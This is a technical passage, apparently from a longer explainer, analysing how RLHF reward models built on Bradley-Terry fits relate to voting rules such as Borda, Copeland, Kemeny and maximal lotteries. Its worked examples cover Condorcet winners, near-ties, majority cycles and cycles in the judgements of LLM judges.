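A developer can also change the rule by changing how labels are recorded. Suppose several people judge each pair, but the dataset records only the majority's choice. Each pair then enters the loss once, so the data are balanced, and an item's number of wins is the number of majority contests it won, which is its Copeland score. The argument that gave the Borda order for separate judgements now gives the Copeland order, even though the model and loss are the same.

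Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and call the method Copeland RLHF. Their proof covers any data in which the weights on the two sides of a pair sum to the same constant for every pair. Weights equal to the vote counts give Borda, and weights of 1 and 0 give Copeland. They assume that no pair splits evenly or that ties are broken. Giving each side of a tied pair a weight of 1/2 would also meet the proof's condition, and would produce the version of Copeland's rule that counts a tie as half a win.

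The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. With majority labels, the loss has no such minimum when there is a Condorcet winner, because that item wins all its comparisons in the data. The penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues allow, (λ/2) Σ r_i², again keeps the scores finite.

In the five-voter profile, the labels are C over A, C over B and A over B, so C has two wins, A has one and B has none. With λ = 0.1, the fitted scores are 1.76 for C, 0 for A and −1.76 for B. With λ = 0.01, they are 3.39, 0 and −3.39. C ranks first in both cases, whereas the fit to the fifteen separate judgements put A first. The gaps between scores depend on the penalty and don't measure how strongly people prefer C.

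Majority labels also make the fit less sensitive to unequal counts. If the labels contain no cycle, scores that match them with wide enough gaps bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the pairs' weights. Misordering any labelled pair adds at least log 2 times its weight to the loss. With a small enough penalty, the fit therefore follows every label, even if some appear more often. But it cannot recover a missing label. If the near-tie data contain only the labels A over C and B over C, equally often, then A and B tie.

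Majority labels discard information about margins. In the near-tie profile, they give A > B > C however small A's lead is. If the labels come from a small sample of people, a narrow majority is also easy to get wrong. When 55% of a population prefers A to B, a majority of three randomly chosen people prefers A only 57% of the time.

### One annotator per comparison

Xiao and colleagues use the same result to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda's rule can miss a Condorcet winner. They argue that developers rarely pay two people to judge the same pair. With only one judgement per pair, that judgement is the majority label, so standard RLHF is already Copeland RLHF. They conclude that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency (it returns the majority order whenever the majorities form a ranking) and Condorcet consistency (it puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one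 exists). An earlier counterexample by Noothigattu and colleagues does not contradict this because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, it relies on different numbers of comparisons for different pairs.

They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of distinct responses to a prompt. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and even one annotator's judgements may form a cycle. Every pair needs a label, because a missing pair would unbalance the data. They also assume that each response has its own free score, which a neural reward model does not provide.

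The theorem follows from the assumption, but its "majority" for each pair is a single recorded label. Its Condorcet winner is therefore a response that won all its recorded comparisons, which may not be the response that most people would prefer to each of the others.

The five-voter profile shows how much the two can differ. Suppose we choose one of the five voters at random for each pair, independently of the other pairs.

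| Sampled labels | Probability | Result of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| C beats A and B | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | C first |
| A beats B and C | 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 | A first |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Three-way tie |

The fit is consistent with the labels in every row, as the theorem guarantees. But C, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first only 36% of the time, less often than A. The last row also ties A with B, although all five voters prefer A to B. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that, under their assumption, the fit can fail to respect a unanimous preference in the available labels.

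If one randomly chosen voter labels all three pairs, the labels form that voter's ranking. C then comes first 60% of the time, but each result reflects only one person's opinion. This case may be closer to practice. Xiao and colleagues cite an OpenAI account in which each labeler was given four to nine responses to rank, although they say they know of no requirement that the labels form a strict ranking.

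Collecting more single labels for the same pairs does not help C either. The assumption of one label per pair no longer holds, and as the pooled shares approach those of the population, the balanced fit returns to the Borda order with A first. Taking a majority vote on each pair helps C, but the improvement is slow as voters are added. C comes first 42% of the time with three random voters per pair and about 72% of the time with 25.

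Single labels are more reliable when people mostly agree. If 90% of people prefer a response to each of its rivals, and a different random person labels each pair, that response wins all its comparisons 73% of the time against three rivals and 43% of the time against eight. Whether RLHF follows the population's majorities therefore depends on how much people agree, a factor the theorem does not include. Xiao and colleagues describe the consistency of current practice as largely incidental, a result of labelling costs. They recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several annotators per pair, and they name the need for extra annotators and data as the method's main limitation.

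## When does the fit put the Condorcet winner first, and what do near-ties do?

On balanced data with every judgement entered separately, the Bradley-Terry order matches the Borda order, so a Condorcet winner comes first in the fit exactly when it has the highest Borda score. For any two items i and j, the difference between their Borda scores has two parts:

B_i − B_j = (p_ij − p_ji) + Σ (p_ik − p_jk), summed over every third item k

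The first part is i's majority margin over j, and the second compares their results against the other items. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every rival, but a rival can still rank above it by doing better against the other items. In the five-voter profile, C leads A by 0.2 head to head but trails A by 0.4 in results against B.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity rules out this kind of overtaking. It requires that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k with a share at least as large as the larger of those two shares. For example, if A beats B with a share of 0.60 and B beats C with a share of 0.70, then A must beat C with a share of at least 0.70.

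Under this condition, an item i that beats j also does at least as well as j against every third item k. There are three cases:

- If j beats k, the condition applies to the chain i, j, k and gives p_ik ≥ p_jk.
- If k beats i, the condition applies to the chain k, i, j and gives p_kj ≥ p_ki, which is the same as p_ik ≥ p_jk.
- Otherwise k does not beat i and j does not beat k, so p_ik is at least 1/2 and p_jk is at most 1/2.

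Every term in the sum above is then zero or positive, so i's Borda score exceeds j's by at least i's majority margin over j. The winner of each majority contest therefore has the higher Borda and Bradley-Terry scores. A majority cycle is impossible because the Borda scores would have to fall at every step around it.

If no pair ties, the majorities form a ranking, and the Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Bradley-Terry orders all match it. The condition as stated puts no direct restriction on a pair that splits evenly, so the orders can differ when there are ties. Suppose A and B tie, A beats C with share 0.90, and B beats C with share 0.60. Copeland's rule ties A with B, and the two Kemeny rankings are A, B, C and B, A, C. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the first of these, because A's Borda score is 1.4 and B's is 1.1. A stricter definition counts an even split as a win for both sides. Tied items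 must then have identical shares against every other item, so they also tie in the fit.

The fitted order can match the majorities even when the Bradley-Terry model is false. Suppose voters follow Condorcet's error model, judging every pair correctly with probability 0.60, and the true order is A > B > C. All three shares are then 0.60, which satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Bradley-Terry scores cannot produce these shares, because odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C would imply odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or a share of 0.69. The balanced fit predicts 0.57 for A over B, 0.57 for B over C and 0.63 for A over C. All three predictions are wrong, but the fitted order is still A > B > C. Rejecting the model, as Tang and colleagues did, therefore does not by itself show that the fitted order departs from the majorities.

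It is less clear how often real preferences meet the condition. Chen (2025), in *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator*, says it is often unrealistic for applications. In Dykstra's taste test, variant 2 beat variant 4 with a share of 0.81 and variant 4 beat variant 1 with a share of 0.60, so the condition requires variant 2 to beat variant 1 with a share of at least 0.81. The actual share was 0.80, a shortfall chance could easily explain.

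The near-tie profile fails by much more. A beats B with share 0.55 and B beats C with share 0.90, so A would need at least 0.90 against C, but it gets only 0.55. In the twenty-voter version, eleven voters rank A first and nine rank it last, so A gets 0.55 against any opponent, however weak. An item that divides people this way will usually violate the condition, because its shares depend more on how many supporters it has than on how good its rivals are.

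Chen's estimator needs only weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k. Chen describes this as the weakest assumption under which a global ranking exists. It does not guarantee that the Bradley-Terry fit puts the Condorcet winner first. The five-voter and near-tie profiles both satisfy it, and the fit puts another candidate first in both. Requiring i's share against k to be at least the smaller of i's share against j and j's share against k is not enough either, because both profiles meet that condition exactly.

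### Two guarantees for a Condorcet winner

Even without any form of transitivity, a Condorcet winner can't come last. With m items, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair adds 1 to the total of the Borda scores because p_ij + p_ji = 1. The average Borda score is therefore (m − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner's score is the sum of m − 1 shares that all exceed 1/2, so it is above average, and some other item must be below average. By the same argument, an item that loses every majority contest can't come first.

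The first guarantee is weak, because a Condorcet winner can still come second to last. Suppose 51 of 100 voters rank A first among four items and the other 49 rank it last. All 100 voters put D below B and C, and they split evenly between B and C. A beats each other item with 0.51 of the vote, for a Borda score of 1.53. B and C each score 0.49 + 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.99, and D scores 0.49. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore places A third, although a majority ranks it first.

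A Condorcet winner is certain to come first if its share in every contest is above q = (m − 1)/m. Its Borda score is then more than (m − 1)q. A rival gets less than 1 − q against the winner and at most 1 against each of the other m − 2 items, so its score is less than m − 1 − q. Both bounds equal (m − 1)²/m, so the winner's score is higher.

No lower threshold works for every profile. With three items, the threshold is 2/3. If 67 of 100 voters rank C > A > B and 33 rank A > B > C, C has a Borda score of 1.34 and A has 1.33. Moving one voter from the first group to the second gives C 1.32 and A 1.34, so the fit puts A first. In the five-voter profile, C wins its contests with only 0.60 of the vote, so the guarantee does not apply.

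The threshold rises quickly with the number of items, to 0.90 for ten items and 0.99 for a hundred. On a long list, almost no items except near-unanimous favourites meet it. The threshold is also set for the worst possible rival, one that unanimously beats every item except the Condorcet winner. Most Condorcet winners that come first in a fit fall below the threshold.

### The near-tie profile

In the near-tie profile, the Borda scores are 1 + 2e for A, 1.4 − e for B and 0.6 − e for C. A's score exceeds B's only when e is greater than 0.4/3, or about 0.133. For any smaller positive e, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A, the Condorcet winner.

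The threshold depends on how badly C loses to B. If B's share against C were q instead of 0.90, A would need e greater than (q − 1/2)/3. This means A's margin over each rival must exceed one third of B's margin over C. B's margin over C is 0.80, so A has to beat each rival by more than 0.27. If B beat C unanimously, A's share against each rival would have to exceed 2/3, which is the general guarantee for three items.

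The table gives the Bradley-Terry scores with C's score fixed at 0, along with the Kemeny ranking.

| e | A's share against B and C | Score of A | Score of B | Bradley-Terry order | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.650 | 1.27 | 1.20 | A > B > C | A > B > C |
| 0.10 | 0.600 | 1.03 | 1.17 | B > A > C | A > B > C |
| 0.05 | 0.550 | 0.80 | 1.16 | B > A > C | A > B > C |
| 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.58 | 1.15 | B > A > C | A > B > C |
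| −0.001 | 0.499 | 0.57 | 1.15 | B > A > C | B > C > A |
| −0.05 | 0.450 | 0.36 | 1.16 | B > A > C | B > C > A |

Strong stochastic transitivity is sufficient for the fit to recover the majority order, but it isn't necessary. At e = 0.15 the shares still violate it, and the fit recovers the majority order anyway.

When e falls from 0.001 to −0.001, one voter in 500 changes sides and A moves from first to last in the Kemeny ranking. A also moves from first to last under Copeland's rule, because it goes from two majority wins to none. But A's Bradley-Terry score falls by about 0.01, and the Bradley-Terry order stays B > A > C.

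Both behaviours occur because the fit depends on sums of preference shares, which change smoothly as a share passes one half. The fitted order is therefore stable near a tied contest, but it doesn't directly show who won that contest. The Kemeny and Copeland rules depend on which side of one half each share falls, so they can follow a narrow majority, but a tiny change in a share can overturn their results.

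A Bradley-Terry order is also unstable wherever two Borda scores are equal. In this profile, A and B swap places at e = 0.133, even though A has a 63% majority over each rival there and the Kemeny ranking does not change.

George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, construct two tables of shares, for any number of items, that differ by an arbitrarily small amount and have opposite Kemeny rankings. Every share in their tables is almost one half. The order from a Bradley-Terry fit would also reverse, because all the majorities have the same size and both tables therefore satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. In the near-tie profile, the fitted order stays the same only because B's large lead over C keeps the Borda scores apart.

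They also show that such a jump does little harm if we measure harm by voters' disagreement with the ranking, which is the sum, over all pairs, of the share of voters who prefer the opposite order. If the sizes of the changes to all the entries of a table, counting both p_ij and p_ji, add up to ε, then the Kemeny ranking of the altered table has at most ε more disagreement on the original table than the best ranking does. In the near-tie profile with e = 0.05, the disagreement is 1.00 for A > B > C and 1.10 for the Bradley-Terry order, B > A > C. The difference is 2e in general, so in this profile the added disagreement from missing the Condorcet winner goes to zero as A's lead does.

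### Sampling near a tie

The shares so far have been exact, but an analyst who has only a sample of comparisons must also allow for chance. If a study collects 100 independent comparisons of each pair in the near-tie profile with e = 0.05, B wins a majority of its comparisons with A about 13% of the time, and the two split 50–50 another 5%. If a coin toss settles the even splits, the sample majority is wrong about 16% of the time.

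A has to win two such contests, and it wins both in about 71% of samples. It loses only to B in another 13%, and only to C in another 13%. Losing only to C creates a majority cycle that is absent from the population. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same samples puts B first about 98% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, A wins both contests in more than 99% of samples, but the fit still puts B first in practically all of them.

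The number of comparisons needed to identify a narrow majority of 1/2 + e grows as 1/e². With n comparisons, the typical error in a share near one half is about 1/(2√n), so shrinking the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Reducing the chance of picking the wrong majority to 5% takes about 270 comparisons when e is 0.05, about 6,800 when e is 0.01 and about 680,000 when e is 0.001.

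A Bradley-Terry fit has similar difficulty with items whose scores are close, as in the synthetic tests by Pukdee and colleagues. In the near-tie profile, A and B are nearly tied head to head, but their fitted scores differ by 0.36, so 100 comparisons per pair are usually enough to determine their fitted order.

Accepting a near-best item can avoid the growing number of comparisons. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) studies data that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and a triangle inequality, which limits how far i can lead k given i's lead over j and j's lead over k. A modified knockout tournament finds an item within a tolerance ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, using on the order of (n/ε²) · log(1/δ) comparisons, where n is now the number of items. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The number of comparisons depends on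 ε, which the analyst chooses, rather than on the unknown lead e, so an exact tie between the top two items does not increase it.

George and Dimitrakakis make a similar trade for the Kemeny rule, without assuming any transitivity. Their method guarantees a ranking whose Kemeny score is close to the minimum, though the ranking itself may be far from the true one. With four items, the worst ranking's score is at most 6 above the best. Coming within 0.6 of the best with 95% probability takes 1,096 comparisons per pair, or 6,576 in total, however close the contests are. In their experiments, the scores were closer to the minimum than this bound guarantees.

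If the comparisons are votes from a fixed electorate, asking different people also helps. For 1,000 voters, their formula gives about 524 voters per pair for the same guarantee. Asking everyone removes the sampling error, but a narrow majority remains narrow. George and Dimitrakakis show that in some electorates, leaving out a single voter can still reverse the whole Kemeny ranking, depending on how the rule breaks ties.

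### Algorithms that recover the Condorcet winner

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, ask which ranking algorithms reach an optimal ranking as independent random comparisons accumulate. An optimal ranking has the smallest pairwise disagreement with the true preference probabilities. When the majority preferences have no cycles or ties, it is the majority order, which puts the Condorcet winner first.

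If the Bradley-Terry model generates the data, rank centrality, which scores items by a random walk among them, recovers an optimal ranking. Rajkumar's thesis, *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), covers more general preferences. It gives conditions under which four popular methods succeed: a matrix version of the Borda count, spectral ranking (the family that includes rank centrality), least squares, and maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. None of the four succeeds for every set of preferences without cycles. Rajkumar proposes an algorithm based on a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between two classes of examples, and proves that it succeeds for all such preferences.

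The Borda count and the balanced Bradley-Terry fit produce the same order, so both recover the majority order exactly when the winner of every majority contest also has the higher Borda score. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees this, and the near-tie profile violates it whenever e is between 0 and 0.133.

*Ranking from Stochastic Pairwise Preferences* (Rajkumar, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2015) describes the earlier result more broadly, as if the matrix Borda algorithm succeeded whenever preferences have no cycles. The near-tie profile is a counterexample to that reading. The paper itself studies preferences that may contain cycles. A Condorcet winner can still exist if the cycle lies among the items below it, and the paper shows that existing algorithms can fail to rank that winner first.

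They provide alternatives that put the Condorcet winner first, with bounds on the number of comparisons required. Rajkumar's thesis gives three: matrix Copeland, unweighted Markov and parametric Markov. A method that counts majority wins has to get the direction of the Condorcet winner's contests right, so the number of comparisons needed for its guarantee grows as 1/e². With 100 comparisons per pair and e = 0.05, counting sample majorities puts A alone in first place only 71% of the time, compared with 2% or less for the Bradley-Terry fit.

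The names Copeland and Borda can mislead because some papers swap them. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse what they call Copeland counting, which ranks items by the number of comparisons they won. On balanced data this gives the Borda order, and so the Bradley-Terry order, in a fraction of the computing time. Their guarantees hold for any preference shares, but don't ensure that a Condorcet winner comes first. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, conversely use Borda's name for a count of majority wins.

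Kline and colleagues' own method declares near-ties to be draws. They grade 97 American employers on racial bias, using responses to fictitious job applications. For each pair of firms, they estimate the probability that one is more biased and use it like a vote share in a Kemeny-type rule. A correct ordering scores λ, a wrong one scores −1, and a draw scores 0. Considered alone, a pair is better ordered than declared a draw only if the share exceeds 1/(1 + λ). An item whose share against every other item exceeds this threshold is certain to get the top grade.

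With λ = 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, and the method grades A and B equal and C below them in the near-tie profile with e = 0.05. With λ = 0.25, the value that Kline and colleagues use for employers, all three items get the same grade, so the caution about A also hides B's 90% majority over C. Draws do not remove the instability completely. When λ is 0.5 and e falls just below zero, A drops from joint first with B to joint last with C.

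## What happens when majorities form a cycle?

A majority cycle among three items leaves no Condorcet winner, and voting rules handle it differently. A Bradley-Terry fit still returns a set of scores, but the cycle can't be detected from them.

### Why no set of scores fits

No scores can follow all three majorities in the cyclic profile, because they would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair ties, some set of scores follows every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Whenever there is a longer cycle, there is also a three-item one, so checking triples is enough. The theorem guarantees only that suitable scores exist. They exist for the five-voter profile too, but the Bradley-Terry fit does not find them.

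The cycle sum measures how far the shares are from fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, define it as the sum of the log-odds around a loop:

cycle sum = log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for each pair equal a score gap, and the gaps around the cycle, (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A), always add up to zero. The log-odds in the cyclic profile add up to 1.99, so no set of scores can reproduce them exactly.

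| Pair | Observed share | Log-odds | Fitted share | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.800 | 1.386 | 0.649 | 0.615 |
| B over C | 0.600 | 0.405 | 0.449 | −0.205 |
| C over A | 0.550 | 0.201 | 0.399 | −0.410 |
| Sum | | 1.992 | | 0.000 |

The balanced fit underestimates all three majorities by the same amount, 0.151, because each item's errors against its two opponents have to cancel. This lowers each share just enough for the log-odds around the cycle to sum to zero, which reverses the two weaker majorities and keeps only A's majority over B.

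Summed over one comparison of each pair, the expected loss is 2.08 with equal scores. A model with a separate probability for each pair could lower it to 1.86. The best Bradley-Terry scores lower it only to 2.01, about a third of the possible improvement. The 0.147 gap between these two models is the sum of the three KL terms, and more data cannot remove it.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this leftover loss. For three items in balanced data, it is at least κC²/18, where C is the cycle sum and κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. For the cyclic profile, the bound is 0.035, well below the actual leftover loss of 0.147. Their proof covers only scores that make no pair more lopsided than it is in the data. The inequality still holds for the best fit, although that fit violates this condition by predicting a 60–40 split between items A and C where the voters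 split 45–55.

A profile can have a large cycle sum without a majority cycle. In the near-tie profile with e = 0.05, the majorities form the ranking A > B > C, but the cycle sum is 2.20, larger than the cyclic profile's. One of the near-tie profile's three log-odds is negative, whereas in a majority cycle all three have the same sign.

### Three rules on the cyclic profile

The Borda scores are 1.25 for A, 0.95 for C and 0.80 for B, so the Bradley-Terry order is A > C > B. Under Copeland's rule, each item wins one contest, so all three tie. A Bradley-Terry fit to majority labels gives the same tie.

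For the twenty-voter version, the Kemeny costs are:

| Ranking | Majorities it contradicts | Kemeny cost |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | C over A | 23 |
| C > A > B | B over C | 25 |
| A > C > B | B over C, C over A | 27 |
| B > C > A | A over B | 33 |
| B > A > C | A over B, C over A | 35 |
| C > B > A | A over B, B over C | 37 |

The Kemeny ranking is A > B > C, which contradicts only the weakest majority. The Bradley-Terry ranking contradicts two majorities, one more than necessary.

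Both methods put A first here, but they can disagree about the winner. Suppose we swap the two larger shares, so that A beats B with 0.60 and B beats C with 0.80. C's majority over A is still the weakest, so the Kemeny ranking remains A > B > C. The Borda scores become 1.05 for A, 1.20 for B and 0.75 for C, and the fit puts B first.

If one of the three pairs is missing, the data no longer contain a loop. The fit then matches the other two pairs exactly, and the missing pair determines the winner:

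- Without C against A, the order is A > B > C.
- Without A against B, the order is B > C > A.
- Without B against C, the order is C > A > B.

Each of these designs compares two items with a common baseline, a method that developers often use to rank AI systems. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of baseline affects the rankings in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4-Turbo judged pairs of answers from 20 AI systems, and each system served in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the systems held the same position in any two rankings, but only 20% held the same position in all 20.

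Yet the average win rates among the 20 systems contained no strict cycle. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied, GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with a win rate of 0.68, and GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus with 0.72. The cycle sum of the log-odds is only 0.19 in size. Small inconsistencies can therefore reorder close competitors when every comparison uses the same baseline.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of systems and fitting a Bradley-Terry model. On balanced data, this gives the Borda order, which ranks each system by its average result against all the others. With an adjustment for answer length, the method raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary baseline, but it does not resolve a cycle, and the ranking still depends on which systems are in the pool.

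### A cycle with no best item

In the symmetric cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with share 2/3, as in the three-voter example that introduced majority cycles. Voters who rank the items can't produce a stronger symmetric cycle, because each ranking agrees with at most two of these three results, so the three shares sum to at most 2. For the same reason, every three-item cycle built from rankings includes a majority of two thirds or less.

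Every item has a Borda score of 1, so the fitted scores are all equal and the model predicts 0.50 for every pair, which is no better than tossing a coin. The cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Every item is also a Copeland winner. Three rankings, A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, tie under the Kemeny rule because each contradicts 4 votes, the fewest possible. A measure of agreement with the Kemeny rule therefore has to count all three as correct.

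No rule that treats the items alike has a basis for choosing a single winner, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the shares unchanged. A training run is likely to choose one anyway. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* points out that random variation in training would give one response a slightly higher reward, and further training would push the AI system towards it. A penalty for moving away from the original system reduces this effect, but it does so by keeping the output close to what the system produced before it learned anyone's preferences.

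### Choosing at random

A maximal lottery avoids an arbitrary choice by assigning probabilities to the items. Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Fishburn studied it further in 1984. Let M_ij be the majority margin of i over j, and let a lottery π choose item i with probability π_i. The lottery is maximal if, for every other lottery π′,

Σ π_i · M_ij · π′_j ≥ 0, summed over all i and j

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over items such that no item or mixture of items has a positive average margin over it. At least one always exists, and linear programming can find one efficiently.

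In a three-item cycle, each item's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins in the cyclic profile are 0.60 for A over B, 0.20 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A. The lottery is therefore

A: 0.20 / 0.90 = 2/9, B: 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9, C: 0.60 / 0.90 = 2/3

The lottery draws C, which beats A by a margin of 0.10, two thirds of the time, and B, which loses to A by 0.60, one ninth of the time. These contributions cancel, so the lottery's average margin against A is zero, as it is against B and C. But any fixed choice loses to another option, because C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C.

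The lottery gives C the highest probability, even though the Bradley-Terry fit ranks C second and the Kemeny ranking puts it last. C is the only item that beats A, and A beats B so heavily that the lottery can give B only a small probability. In the symmetric cycle, each item gets probability 1/3.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), introduced by Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, trains an AI system towards the same kind of lottery. It fits a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Two copies of the system then compete, each trained to produce the response that the model predicts people will prefer. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither copy can gain by changing its strategy alone. The equilibrium strategy is a maximal lottery because a preference share is half the margin plus one half, so using shares instead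 of margins does not change the equilibria. In practice, NLHF also penalises departures from a reference system, so it matches the lottery only when that penalty is negligible.

### The case for the lottery and its costs

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes this method as a replacement for standard RLHF. The lottery needs only pairwise comparisons, which developers already collect, and it gives any Condorcet winner probability 1. It also protects against irrelevant alternatives, options whose presence should not affect a choice between others. In the five-voter profile, if A and C are the only items, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks C first, as the three-to-two majority does. If B is added, which every voter ranks below A, the fit ranks A first. The lottery chooses C in both cases.

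Removing an item with zero probability leaves the lottery maximal, but removing one with positive probability may not. In the cyclic profile, dropping B leaves C with a majority over A, so C's probability rises from 2/3 to 1. *Jackpot!* claims independence of irrelevant alternatives only in a probabilistic sense. It cites Brandl and Brandt's proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy probabilistic versions of the main conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Gölz and colleagues add a separate argument based on average utility.

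A lottery can draw a poor response. One user in nine would receive B, although 80% of voters prefer A. Two users who ask the same question may also get different answers for no reason that either could discover. A lottery doesn't provide a full ranking, so it is better suited to a system that must produce one response than to a leaderboard.

An item's probability can also fall when its support rises. If A's share against B rose from 0.80 to 0.85 and the other shares stayed the same, A's probability would fall from 2/9 to 1/5 and C's would rise to 7/10. Nine ballots for A > B > C, eight for C > A > B and three for B > C > A produce the shares after this change. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the same change raises A's score relative to both rivals.

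The lottery is also unstable near a tied contest. As C's lead over A shrinks to zero, the probabilities approach 1/4 for A and 3/4 for C. Once A has any lead over C, A is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. With 100 comparisons per pair, A beats C in the sample about 13% of the time, and C then usually drops out of the lottery.

For 100 responses, a preference model also has to learn a separate share for each of the 4,950 pairs, while a Bradley-Terry model needs only 99 score differences. A neural network can generalise between pairs, but errors in its estimates can create or remove a cycle.

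Liu and colleagues present NLHF as a way to preserve minority preferences because it can produce several responses. They prove that, without ties, its equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Without ties, NLHF therefore produces several responses only when majorities form a cycle, however much voters disagree. In the near-tie profile, A gets probability 1 even though nine of the twenty voters rank it last.

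### When theory predicts cycles

Liu and colleagues also prove that if at least three people rank the responses, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. Their first theorem assumes impartial culture, meaning that every ranking is equally likely and people choose independently. With n responses, the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Dong and colleagues cite this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the theorem is about a growing number of responses.

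Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. With three voters and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or one in eighteen, form a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so on average 6.7 of them cycle. We can split n responses into about n/3 triples that don't overlap. These triples cycle independently, so the chance that none of them cycles falls exponentially with n.

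The second theorem allows some responses to be better than others. It uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight λ_i and each voter builds a ranking from the top by drawing one remaining response at a time, with probability proportional to its weight. The theorem requires all weights to stay within fixed bounds, so no response can become overwhelmingly better than the rest as the number of responses grows.

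Under this model, a random voter prefers i to j with probability λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the weights all differ, the population behind the sample has no majority cycle. The cycles come from asking only a few people about a long list, and adding voters while the list stays fixed eventually removes them. The theorem is therefore good evidence that small panels produce cyclic majorities, but not that large populations have them.

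A Condorcet winner can exist even when some responses form a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with shares of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. The fourth also has the highest Borda score, so both the lottery and a balanced Bradley-Terry fit choose it. In their model, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls much more slowly than the chance of no cycle. With three voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

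### Measured cycles

There is less evidence on cycles in real votes. For three responses, Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of them, but real electorates are not random mixtures. They also cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard, which establishes that cycles occur in real data but not how often. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human judgements of long answers to questions, but reports cycle rates only for language models acting as judges.

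Those rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25%. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Xu and colleagues found non-transitive judgements on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions. The rate depended on which three systems it compared and was highest for three of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates were 20.9% to 22.9%, and the order in which it saw the answers affected at least one comparison on over 96% of instructions.

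How a study treats ties can determine whether it finds cycles. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) showed each pair of texts to six small language models in both orders and counted a tie when a model's preference changed with the order. They found no strict cycles in either of two collections of texts. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were triples in which a model tied A with B and B with C but preferred one of A and C to the other. These made up between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples. This pattern is compatible with one score per item, because two gaps too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

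Cycles in single judgements can also arise when the Bradley-Terry model is true. If three items are equally good and each pair is judged once, the judgements form a cycle a quarter of the time. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Rank?* that the judges they tested do depart from the model. They asked three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to prioritise homeless households and emergency patients. The proportion of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases, n, grew, whereas it shrinks as 1/n² in a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores.

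This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding items to the equally spaced model widens the range of scores, so a random triple becomes easier to order. The experiment instead varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same dataset. A random subset has the same expected proportion of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever model produced the judgements. The comparison between judges is more informative. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings between runs, so a low cycle rate does not guarantee a repeatable ranking.

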